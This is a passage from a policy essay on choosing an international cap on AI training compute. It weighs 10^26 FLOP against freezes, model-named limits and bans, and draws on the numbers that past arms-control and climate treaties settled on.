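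Two governments could therefore make honest technical arguments for different exponents. One that feared superintelligence most would want 10^24 with intrusive inspections. Another that refused to admit inspectors, or doubted that they would find everything, could argue that only 10^26 or 10^27 was enforceable. They would be disagreeing about danger and trust, and since all these figures are round, roundness would not help them choose.

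### Whether precedent favours 10^26

Schelling observed that negotiators often lose interest in other options once there is a conspicuous precedent. Of the powers of ten in the debate, 10^26 is the strongest candidate for such a precedent because it has appeared in a presidential order, an export rule and several state bills. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that it had "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". American officials and company lawyers have worked with it for three years, and Chinese readers have seen it in news reports about the American order. It would be a natural figure to mention early in the talks.

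Almost all of this repetition comes from one country. The state bills followed the federal order, so they make the figure more familiar but don't show that other people would arrive at it independently. The EU chose 10^25 soon afterwards for much the same models. A Chinese negotiator might also distrust the American figure because American officials find it obvious. If China wanted a lower cap, it could cite the European figure as an equally respectable precedent.

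A bigger difficulty is that 10^26 is only a reporting threshold in American law, and developers have since trained models beyond it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the American order and the EU's AI Act set their thresholds for different purposes. The purpose of a cap differs from both even more than they differ from each other.

Of the four draft treaties with two levels, three set the ban at 100 times the lower level, and the 2023 draft set it at 1,000 times. Both Aguirre and Miotti et al. require licences from 10^25, the EU's figure, and ban training above 10^27. Negotiators who started oversight at 10^26, the American reporting threshold, and kept the ratio of 100 would set the ban at 10^28. A government that wanted a high cap could therefore cite the American precedent against a ban at 10^26, while a rival could cite it in favour, arguing that officials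 had already picked 10^26 as the level where special danger might begin.

None of the five drafts sets its ban at 10^26. Three set it lower and two set it higher, so 10^26 could still serve as a compromise, especially if negotiators average exponents. But its appeal would then depend on the positions on either side, which would differ in a real negotiation.

The American government has also moved away from compute figures. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that defines a "covered frontier model" by its abilities in cybersecurity. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that agencies must develop a classified process for testing models and setting the threshold, and that the director of the National Security Agency will determine which models cross it. A secret threshold cannot replace 10^26 as a focal point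 because it cannot guide a rival's expectations. But the order does weaken the old figure's authority, since an American delegation that proposed 10^26 would have to explain why China should accept a number that Washington no longer uses for its own companies.

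## Other candidates: a current model, a freeze or a ban

Instead of starting with a number, negotiators could agree to build nothing larger than an existing model, to stop at whatever level they had reached, or to ban a whole class of AI systems. People can understand any of these ideas without knowing what 10^26 means.

### A limit named after a model

The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from March 2023. It called on all AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The letter quotes an OpenAI statement that leading developers might one day agree to limit the growth of compute, and it says that the time had come, but it defines its own limit by reference to GPT-4 rather than an amount of compute.

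A model is easier to picture than a number. Anyone could try GPT-4 and form an opinion about what such a system could do, but 10^26 operations mean little to most people. Governments also know more about the effects of existing models than about those of future ones. Scher and colleagues used the performance of the best existing AI to judge how much computing hardware appeared safe.

There is also only one largest training run at any time. A negotiator who proposes 10^26 has to explain why the exponent should not be 25 or 27, but "the largest run so far" has no similar alternatives to rule out.

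Outsiders rarely know how large that run was. Leading developers usually keep their figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's limited disclosure of its own figures. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Estimates based on partial information can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^26 to 10^27.

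Someone may also have trained a larger model without saying so. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, a record set in 2025 would probably have been broken by the end of 2026.

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute from its scores on standard tests. The method is reasonable if developers get similar results from similar amounts of compute, but it will overestimate the compute of a developer that trains more efficiently than others. It would also make a treaty slightly circular, because negotiators would be using compute as a proxy for ability when the compute figure was itself estimated from ability.

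Partial disclosure does not help much. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, but outsiders could still only guess which ones. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that the statement was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reader replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above that level, while several versions of its Opus model were probably below it.

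A government could order its companies to reveal their training compute figures, but it would then have to share them with its rival, and the rival would have to believe them. The two governments would also need to agree on what the figures included. This matters more now than when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

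A reference model also goes out of date quickly. GPT-4 was the obvious comparison in March 2023, but Grok 4 used roughly 23 times as much compute, based on estimates for both. If talks lasted two years, the model negotiators had in mind might well change before they finished.

Naming a model would also put one company's product into a treaty. If the model were American, China would be accepting a limit defined by whatever an American company happened to have built. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes limits on loss, which would at least avoid that problem.

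The 2023 letter did not bring about a pause, but its failure is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 was a good choice of limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time.

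### A freeze at today's level

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree to freeze training compute at its current level. They would not have to agree on which level is dangerous, or on whether a dangerous level is close. Both sides would already know roughly what the current level is, and neither would have to give up a model it had built. Old borders have similar advantages, which may be why Schelling found that they tend to survive.

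Amodei's recent statements show that parties can negotiate over a freeze before anyone mentions a figure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that, a month later, he said he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. His condition covered participation and verification but did not specify exactly what would be frozen.

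Governments may reject even an obvious option. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts expected no agreement on a slowdown at the September summit, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for one.

If the two governments wanted a freeze, they would have to decide what to hold constant. They could set a common ceiling at the world's largest run, hold each side to its own largest run, or fix the number of chips each side owns. Suppose the leader's largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the follower's is 5 × 10^25. The leader has ten million H100 chips and the follower has one million, each running at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. These figures are invented, except for the leader's largest run, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. The table shows the largest run each side could carry out. Without a ceiling,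 this is taken to be a run that uses a tenth of the side's chips for 100 days.

| What the parties freeze | Leader's largest run (FLOP) | Follower's largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A common ceiling | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Each side's own record | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Each side's stock of chips | 3.5 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

A common ceiling lets the follower catch up in model size. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it would need about five months to reach the ceiling. But the leader could still train more models. If both sides used all their chips for training, the leader could complete about 250 runs a year at the ceiling and the follower about 25. The leader could use the extra runs to test new algorithms and training data. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better algorithms and data would let AI continue to advance under a compute ceiling,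 even one below the amount developers commonly use.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives another reason why the leader might lose less than it fears. In Gan's mathematical model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to pick up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

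Limiting each side to its own record for training compute would preserve the tenfold gap for as long as the agreement lasted. The superpowers accepted unequal numbers of missile launchers in the SALT I freeze of 1972, but the follower in this case would be promising never to do something its rival had already done. An agreement with no end date would keep the follower in second place permanently, which Salib argues China will not accept.

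A freeze on chips would also favour the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited estimates that American firms would make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025, and at least 50 times as many in 2026, adjusted for performance. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites a similar estimate that the 2026 output of Huawei, China's main producer, will be 1–2% of American output, measured by computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap in total stocks is probably smaller than the gap in production, because China also has imported chips.

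Even so, a follower might prefer a chip freeze to no agreement. If the leader in the example added five million chips next year and the follower added 100,000, the leader's advantage would grow from ten times to almost 14 times, whereas a freeze would keep it at ten. A follower that expected its own chip industry to catch up eventually would see less to gain from a freeze.

The effect of a chip freeze would also depend on its rule for replacing worn-out chips. Feith puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. If each side could replace old chips one for one, the gap in computing power would widen even though the number of chips stayed the same. A freeze would therefore have to limit total performance, and negotiators would again have to argue about units.

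A chip freeze does have one advantage over a ceiling. If the parties limit only the size of training runs, their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, this growth makes cooperation unsustainable after 18.9 months. Fixing the stock of chips would remove that source of pressure, but it would let both sides train larger models, as the table shows.

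The leader would probably want a freeze on records or chips, and the follower would probably want a common ceiling. Both governments could announce support for a freeze and still disagree about most of what it required. They might also disagree about how long it should last. The 2023 letter called for at least six months, while MIRI wants a halt until developers can build superintelligence safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals expect the limits to end eventually, because broad restrictions mean giving up benefits.

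### The rush before the cut-off

If the two governments announced a freeze in advance, each would have a reason to do as much as it could before the cut-off date. The incentive is strongest when each side's allowance depends on its own record. In the example, the follower could raise its record sevenfold, from 5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, by putting a tenth of its chips on a single run for 100 days, or 70-fold by using all of them. The model would not have to be good, since only its compute would count. A chip freeze would also encourage both sides to buy or build as many chips as possible before it began.

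A common ceiling gives the leader less reason to rush, because a new record would raise the limit for its rival too. But developers would still want to finish their next models if they could keep using them, and most proposals would let them. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers a regime based on Scher and colleagues' draft, would let people keep using existing AI systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous.

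*The Closing Window* also explains that if that stopped being true, governments would have to monitor what people did with the dangerous systems and control even small groups of chips capable of running them. This might be too difficult, so it would be far easier never to train such systems. A rush to train systems before the cut-off could therefore create the problem that a freeze is supposed to prevent.

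Negotiators could avoid the rush by choosing a date that falls before the talks became public. But they would have to rely on records of past training runs, which developers have kept secret and rivals cannot easily check. A company halfway through an expensive run would also lobby hard for a later date.

### Stopping below the frontier

MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, which it distinguishes from preventing any advance on today's AI. Somebody worried about job losses might want to prevent any advance, because even slightly better models could put more people out of work. MIRI hopes that dangerous AI would have to be more capable than the best existing models, but it does not know by how much, so it recommends keeping new models well below the frontier.

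Algorithmic progress strengthens this argument. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a model trained a year from now at a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be about as capable as one trained today with 1.5 × 10^27. MIRI's cap of 10^24 is 1/500 of Grok 4's estimated compute. At the same rate of progress, it would take between five and six years for a model trained at the cap to match one trained today with 5 × 10^26. MIRI would try to slow that progress by restricting research and limiting monitored training runs to algorithms that predate the agreement.

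This margin of safety makes the limit less simple to justify. A government that proposes "no further" can point to what already exists, but one that proposes going back to 10^24 has to explain why it chose that level, which requires some view of the danger.

A low cap could also favor the leader, even if it were the same for both sides. If both kept their existing models, the leader in the example would still have one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The follower would have nothing larger than 5 × 10^25 FLOP and could not train a model to match it. The follower would be about as far behind as if each side had been frozen at its own largest training run. It might gain on the leader by improving the models it already had, but Scher and colleagues' draft limits such improvements to 10^23 FLOP.

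### A ban on a class of systems

Schelling thought "no gas" had worked as a limit because any partial rule would have needed explaining. By the same reasoning, a ban on superintelligence should be clearer than a limit on the size of training runs. A ban sets no number that a government could ask to raise slightly, for example from 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an essay on an internet forum, applies this idea to whole policies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-like abilities. Its main example is "Shut it all down", MIRI's call for governments to jointly halt research on smarter-than-human systems. Ordinary people can understand this policy by comparing it with nuclear disarmament or the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

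The essay is mainly about how policies spread. It suggests that a large group can coordinate on only about five words, and that people distort a policy as they pass it on, sometimes to suit themselves. If the original is simple and conspicuous, listeners can work out what everyone else must be supporting and correct the mistakes. They cannot do this with a policy of shutting everything down once models show signs of deception, because each person can interpret the condition differently. The essay makes the same objection to a compute cap, since people will ask why the limit is that particular number. A cap could become focal only once people saw its number as the obvious one to choose.

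Experts on AI policy may already regard 10^26 in this way, but the public almost certainly does not. It is also unclear how much public understanding would matter. The essay is about large numbers of people who broadly want the same thing and need to coordinate. Two governments with lawyers can coordinate on a text much longer than five words. Simplicity would help them more in defending the treaty at home or accusing each other of breaking it.

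Simple policies also compete with each other. The essay lists three other focal policies: accelerating AI development, beating China, and allowing only one organisation to work on AGI. It predicts that "We must beat China" will attract more support than a shutdown, because American attempts to stay ahead give the Chinese government a reason to race, which makes the slogan look more justified. A reader objected that people usually start coordinating around an idea after it has spread, without much reflection. If so, campaigners could not simply design a focal policy and expect governments to adopt it.

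The bigger problem with a ban is defining what it covers. Soldiers could usually tell whether an enemy had used gas, but an inspector watching a training run cannot tell whether the resulting model will be superintelligent. Testing the model after training would be too late to prevent a superintelligent one from being built.

MIRI therefore fell back on compute limits in its own draft agreement. The "Compute Pause Button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues also needs a threshold, though its name sounds as simple as a ban, and they devote a section to comparing ways of setting one. The forum essay's "Only One Org" policy needs one too, because governments would make training beyond a certain level of compute illegal for everyone else.

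A ban on all training would need no threshold, but few governments would accept one because it would also stop work on small and apparently harmless models. Exceptions like those in MIRI's draft would help, but officials would have to decide where each one ended. An exemption for one international laboratory would be even harder to defend, because a dangerous model might be just as dangerous if that laboratory had it.

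Some bans do not need a numerical limit. For example, officials can apply the rule Bessent described in November, about keeping humans involved in military decisions, without knowing how much compute went into the system. But that rule governs how armies use AI and does not stop a company from training a more powerful model. It is probably easier to accept than a cap, since neither side has to give up an advantage in developing AI.

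### Writing the limit down

Negotiators who agreed on a common ceiling would still have to choose a number, because inspectors would need one. Suppose the two governments froze training compute at Grok 4's level, estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and wanted to round it to the nearest power of ten. On a linear scale, the nearest is 10^26, which is 4 × 10^26 away, while 10^27 is 5 × 10^26 away. On a logarithmic scale, the nearest is 10^27, because it is twice the estimate, while 10^26 is a fifth of it.

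A ceiling of 10^26 would be lower than the compute of at least one existing model, so it would not really be a freeze. A ceiling of 10^27 would let developers double the estimated record, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, but it would also allow for that estimate being too low by a factor of two. With that margin, xAI would not have to reveal its exact figure, and negotiators would be unlikely to ban another model of Grok 4's size by accident. They could also choose 5 × 10^26, which is a round number in the ordinary sense, but that would leave no margin for error and would tie the treaty closely to one company's model.

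If negotiators wanted a power of ten for a freeze, 10^27 would therefore make more sense than 10^26. But if a developer turned out to have trained a model with more compute than that, say 2 × 10^27, negotiators would have to round up to 10^28 or ask that developer to accept a limit below what it had already used.

MIRI seems to have reached 10^24 in much the same way, starting from a ban. A freeze or a ban can therefore be combined with a power of ten, but neither leads naturally to 10^26.

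Powers of ten are much less suitable for a freeze that limits each side to its own record. Suppose the leader's largest run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the follower's was 2 × 10^26. Rounding both on a logarithmic scale would give 10^27 and 10^26, turning a 2.5-fold gap into a tenfold one. If the follower's record were 4 × 10^26, both would round to 10^27 and the gap would disappear. The follower would be unlikely to let so much depend on a disputed estimate, so the two sides would need more precise figures. A freeze on chips would not need a limit in FLOP, and any round number in it would be a quantity of hardware.

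## The numbers that rival states have settled on before

Rival governments have often had to agree on numerical limits for things as different as battleships, missiles, nuclear explosions and greenhouse gases. They usually started from what each side already had and rounded the result, but seldom to a power of ten.

### Midpoints and round numbers

In their chapter of Schuessler and van der Rijt's book, Jonas Brown and William Zartman say that the most "mindless" way to use a focal point is to pick a number between two positions simply because it is neither of them. The number is usually the halfway point and sometimes a round number nearby, though their own examples are more varied.

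In 2002, rebels in southern Sudan wanted the south to receive 60% of the revenue from its oil wells, while the government in Khartoum wanted to keep 90%, leaving the south 10%. The midpoint was 35%, but they agreed on 50%. In the talks on the North American Free Trade Agreement, the United States wanted a 65% threshold in a rule on the origin of cars, and Canada would go no higher than 60%. They settled on 62.5%, which is exactly halfway but less round than either proposal. In South Africa, the ruling National Party wanted a 75% majority for an important constitutional vote, and the African National Congress (ANC) wanted two-thirds. The National Party offered 70%, a round number about halfway between them, but the ANC refused and got two-thirds.

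The parties settled on an equal split in the first of these negotiations, an exact midpoint in the next, and one side's opening demand in the last. Brown and Zartman chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each kind of outcome occurs.

Even when the history is well documented, it can be hard to say why negotiators chose a particular number. Under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, a 51-member council decides whether to inspect the site of a suspected nuclear test. The United States wanted approval to require a simple majority of 26 votes, and China wanted two-thirds, or 34. The treaty requires 30. According to Brown and Zartman, China offered 31 before the parties settled on 30. Another chapter of the book, by Mordechai Melamud and Rudolf Schuessler, says that China proposed 30 itself. Thirty is both the midpoint of 26 and 34 and the only multiple of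 ten between them, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

The gaps in most of these cases were small, but negotiators on the law of the sea faced a much larger one. Britain and the United States claimed territorial waters three miles wide, a distance originally based on the range of a cannon. France claimed six miles and Russia 12, and by 1974 some coastal states wanted 200. In 1960, an American and Canadian compromise of six miles of territorial sea and six more of fishing rights failed by one vote. The 1982 convention gives coastal states 12 miles of territorial sea and economic rights out to 200 miles.

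The negotiators used both 12 and 200, for different purposes, instead of looking for one number in between. The AI proposals that require licences above 10^25 FLOP and ban training above 10^27 also use two numbers in this way.

### Battleships: stopping where the fleets stood

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that the three countries build no more of them for at least ten years and scrap those under construction. In his speech, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he argued that each building programme led to another, so it was impracticable to regulate the competition while it continued, and the only way out was "to end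 it now". Under his proposal, the United States would give up 15 new ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, reports that the US Navy had instead recommended that the American and British battle fleets grow to 1,000,000 tons each, with 600,000 for Japan. One million is a power of ten, but the United States did not propose this plan. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, later recalled that the Navy's figures reflected its needs and would have increased American armaments instead of limiting them. Douglas, in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, reports that Roosevelt and a senior naval officer, William Pratt, therefore based the American proposal on existing strength.

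Existing strength also depended on how ships were counted. The American experts counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were, which put Japan's strength at 53% of America's. By the US Navy's own figures, Japan had 68% if only ships in commission counted, 84% if the oldest designs were also left out, and 97% if only ships under construction or authorised counted. Hughes proposed a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, which gave Japan 60%.

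Japan's navy calculated that it needed 70% of the American navy's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy had made much the same calculation, so it wanted Japan to have less. Japan accepted 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. They also let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Japanese schoolchildren had helped to pay for. The ratio stayed at 60% because the parties made concessions on other things.

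The encyclopedia article *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) calls Hughes's proposal an "anchor" for the talks. The final ratio, 5:5:3, was the one Hughes proposed, so it may also have been a focal point. Its small whole numbers made it easy to remember and defend. But Hughes also had the advantage of announcing a complete plan on the first day, and Britain and Japan both had reason to fear an expensive race against American shipyards.

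The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits each new capital ship to 35,000 tons. The largest ships that the United States and Japan kept were 32,600 and 33,800 tons, so the limit was slightly above both. Britain already had a larger ship, the 41,200-ton *Hood*, and the treaty let it keep her. The limits on the total size of each fleet look less tidy but fit the limit on individual ships:

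- United States and Britain: 525,000 tons each, or 15 ships of 35,000 tons
- Japan: 315,000 tons, or nine ships
- France and Italy: 175,000 tons each, or five ships

The American total was also within 1,000 tons of the tonnage the United States would have after completing two ships and scrapping two others. The ratio, the ship size and the existing fleet together explain the 525,000-ton figure much better than roundness does.

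The same treaty used a power of ten when it limited warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons. *Washington Naval Treaty*, an online encyclopedia article, says that Britain suggested this limit because it wanted to keep ships it already had. As with battleships, negotiators seem to have looked for a convenient figure slightly above the size of existing ships, and this time it was a power of ten. The figure was round only in English tons, and the treaty also gives it as 10,160 metric tons.

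Navies soon treated the 10,000-ton limit as a target. By 1927, according to Braisted, Britain was building 13 cruisers of this size, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had authorised eight. Developers could treat a cap on training compute the same way, planning their largest runs to finish just below it.

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit the total tonnage of their cruisers. The Americans proposed up to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and later offered 400,000. The British wanted enough cruisers to bring their total to about 600,000 tons. The conference failed even though all these figures were round numbers.

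At the same conference, the British revealed that they had measured their capital ships in a different kind of ton. By the American measure, the British fleet came to about 604,000 tons, which made the true ratio closer to 6:5:3. The treaty gave precise figures and defined the ton, but the three governments did not discover until five years later that they had been counting differently.

### Missiles and warheads

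The Soviet Union and the United States also began with a freeze. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they agreed in 1972 to hold their missile forces at roughly the levels they had reached, including some launchers under construction. A Defense Department history gives limits of 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet intercontinental missiles, as well as 950 Soviet missiles on 62 submarines. The intercontinental missile limits were not round numbers because they were based on what each side already had or was building.

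The United States accepted the lower number because it had more warheads, which the agreement did not limit, and more accurate missiles. It could also fit several warheads to one missile and aim each at a different target. The inequality was unpopular in Congress, which asked for equal limits in any later treaty.

President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal limits at Vladivostok in 1974. *1974 Arms Control Talks Between Soviet, US Leaders in Vladivostok in Facts* (2014), a news summary, reports that each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers. Up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry multiple warheads. The leaders publicly committed to equality before they published a figure. Their joint statement, in Ford Library's *Strategic Arms Limitations Talks*, refers to "the principle of equality and equal security" but mentions only "a certain agreed aggregate number".

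The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Ford saying that a combination of the two sides' proposals could be the foundation for an agreement, and Brezhnev complaining that the American position had hardened. This bargaining explains why they settled between their earlier offers, but not why they chose 2,400 over 2,300 or 2,500. When the two governments exchanged inventories for the SALT II treaty in 1979, the United States declared 2,283 missile launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union declared 2,504. The midpoint is 2,393.5, so 2,400 was both round and close to the middle. But those inventories date from five years after Vladivostok, so they only hint at the original reasoning. SALT II would have lowered the limit to 2,250, but the US Senate never ratified it.

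Brown and Zartman note that the two governments easily accepted the principle of equality but struggled to decide whether it should apply to the number of missiles, their types or something else. In later talks on tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union, which had more weapons, wanted both sides to cut by the same proportion, while NATO wanted both to finish with equal numbers. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted NATO's principle in 1988, and the parties signed a treaty two years later.

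Mikhail Troitskiy, who wrote the arms control chapter in Schuessler and van der Rijt's book, concludes from such cases that governments mostly argue about principles and settle the numbers fairly easily once they agree on those. For example, the New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and senior negotiators told an interviewer that this figure had not been difficult to agree on. The two presidents had already narrowed the range to between 1,500 and 1,675 in 2009. That range included the rounder figures of 1,500 and 1,600, so the negotiators evidently did not feel bound to choose the roundest number.

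Counting rules also affected what 1,550 meant. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A few months before the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing its main limits for another year. Keeping the existing number was an obvious choice for a government that did not want to negotiate a new one, regardless of why that number was chosen in 2010.

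Officials have also discussed a power of ten for warheads. Troitskiy describes two popular arguments in Moscow and Washington, that a superpower should have at least as many warheads as all the smaller nuclear powers combined and that it needed about ten times as many as any one of them. Both led to a minimum of about 1,000. In 2013, President Barack Obama said the United States could cut its deployed warheads by up to a third, which would have left about 1,030. Russian officials had already described 1,000 as the lowest level they might consider, but the two countries never made it a treaty limit.

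They have also disagreed about a power of ten in space law. Russia wants outer space to begin at an altitude of 100 kilometres, while the United States prefers a definition based on whether a vehicle relies on its wings or moves in orbit. The choice would affect which high-flying weapons are legal, because a 1967 treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in outer space. The United States opposes the 100-kilometre boundary because of its consequences, even though 100 is a round number.

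### Nuclear tests: 150 kilotons and zero

Yield, the energy released by a nuclear explosion, resembles training compute more than a count of ships or missiles does, because inspectors cannot observe it afterwards and have to estimate it from indirect evidence. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground weapons tests with yields above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT.

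The United States and the Soviet Union set their limit on nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, although 100 would have been a rounder number. They probably chose such a high figure because both wanted to go on testing most of the weapons they were developing. The limits of detection do not explain it, since seismologists could detect much smaller explosions.

Estimates of yield from seismic waves could be wrong by about a factor of two, as can outsiders' estimates of training compute. The two governments still kept the 150-kiloton limit instead of choosing a very coarse one, and agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. American officials nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and the treaty did not take effect until 1990, after the parties agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

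Negotiators of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty stopped looking for an acceptable yield and agreed to ban all nuclear explosions. Troitskiy considers zero one of the most powerful focal points in arms control. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also set the limit at zero, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more missiles than the United States. The appeal of zero would follow from Schelling's argument about poison gas.

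But zero can be difficult to enforce. If every country gave up its nuclear weapons, a government that secretly kept a few would gain a large advantage. Troitskiy therefore thinks a world with no nuclear weapons might be unstable, even though a limit of zero is clear. Secret sites pose a milder form of this problem for very low compute caps.

### Climate and pollution targets

The 2 °C limit on global warming is a round number that influenced policy for decades. Carlo Jaeger and Julia Jaeger argued in 2011 that it is best understood as a focal point. They traced it to a passing remark in an early paper on climate policy and rejected the view that it separates safety from catastrophe. Damage increases with warming, with no known threshold at exactly 2 °C, much as no known threshold separates safe from dangerous amounts of training compute.

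The climate target differs from a compute cap in two ways that make it weaker evidence than it first appears. It sets a shared goal without telling any government how much to cut. A country can support 2 °C and still leave most of the work to others, whereas a compute cap would immediately stop particular projects. Governments also found it easy to add a second number. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they promised to stay well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C, which small island states had demanded because rising seas threatened them. These numbers are round only in Celsius, since in Fahrenheit they become 3.6 and 2.7 degrees.

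The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set most rich countries' emission limits as percentages of their 1990 emissions. The European Union promised a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, though the United States never ratified the protocol. Some countries could increase their emissions. Although the baseline year was round and the percentages were simple, the resulting amounts of carbon dioxide were not round numbers.

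Since 1990 had already passed, no government could raise its baseline by polluting more, but the choice of year still favored some countries. Russia's emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy after 1990, so Russia could meet its target without making any cuts. If an AI freeze used a past baseline, each government would likewise look for the date when its position had been strongest.

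Governments used percentages for other pollutants as well. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, a group of European countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries cut ozone-damaging chemicals by a fixed percentage, while developing countries had ten more years to comply. The parties later moved to a complete ban. A round percentage lets countries of different sizes follow the same simple rule, but they must agree on the starting amount from which to measure the cut.

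### What the precedents suggest for compute

The table gives the most likely source of each number. In several cases, more than one explanation fits.

| Agreement | Limit | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | 525,000 tons of US capital ships | Existing fleet, 5:5:3 ratio and ship size |
| Washington, 1922 | 35,000 tons per capital ship | Just above most existing ships |
| Washington, 1922 | 10,000 tons per cruiser | Existing British ships |
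| SALT I, 1972 | 1,054 US and 1,618 Soviet missiles | Status quo |
| Vladivostok, 1974 | 2,400 missiles and bombers each | Equality, then a round middle figure |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | 150 kilotons | Probably military need |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | No nuclear tests | Appeal of zero |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentages of 1990 emissions | Status quo on a past date |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads | Bargaining within a narrow range |
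| Paris, 2015 | Well below 2 °C | Roundness and precedent |

The cruiser limit is the only power of ten in the table, but this weakens the case for 10^26 less than it seems to. The powers of ten nearest to 35,000 tons are 10,000 and 100,000, and neither would have been a sensible limit for a battleship. A limit of 1,000 missiles in 1974 would have required each side to destroy more than half its arsenal, and a limit of 10,000 would have restricted neither side. Governments had little reason to consider powers of ten for quantities that differed so little between rival states. Training compute varies much more, and experts on it already think in exponents.

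The precedents suggest that a power of ten has little influence when a government dislikes its consequences. The US Navy's million tons, the 1,000-warhead limit and Russia's 100-kilometre boundary all failed, although the other people involved could recognise each number at once. The 10,000-ton cruiser limit succeeded, but it also protected ships that Britain wanted to keep. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and historians may have overlooked others.

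None of the arms agreements in the table settled a tenfold disagreement by choosing a number in between. The American and Soviet missile totals differed by about a tenth when the two governments exchanged figures in 1979. In Geneva, a twofold gap between the American and British cruiser proposals prevented agreement. If the American and Chinese positions on compute were 10^25 and 10^27, they would be a hundredfold apart, and there is little historical reason to expect that proposing 10^26 alone would close the gap. Concessions on something else, such as chip exports, might help more, as the promise about Pacific fortifications helped persuade Japan.

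Rival states most often started from what they already had. A common ceiling on training runs chosen this way would be slightly above the compute used to train the largest existing model. The margin would depend on how well negotiators could measure that compute. Naval negotiators could set the battleship limit less than 10% above the largest American and Japanese ships because they knew how large those ships were. Negotiators without exact figures for the largest training runs would need a wider margin, which a ceiling of 10^27 would give them.

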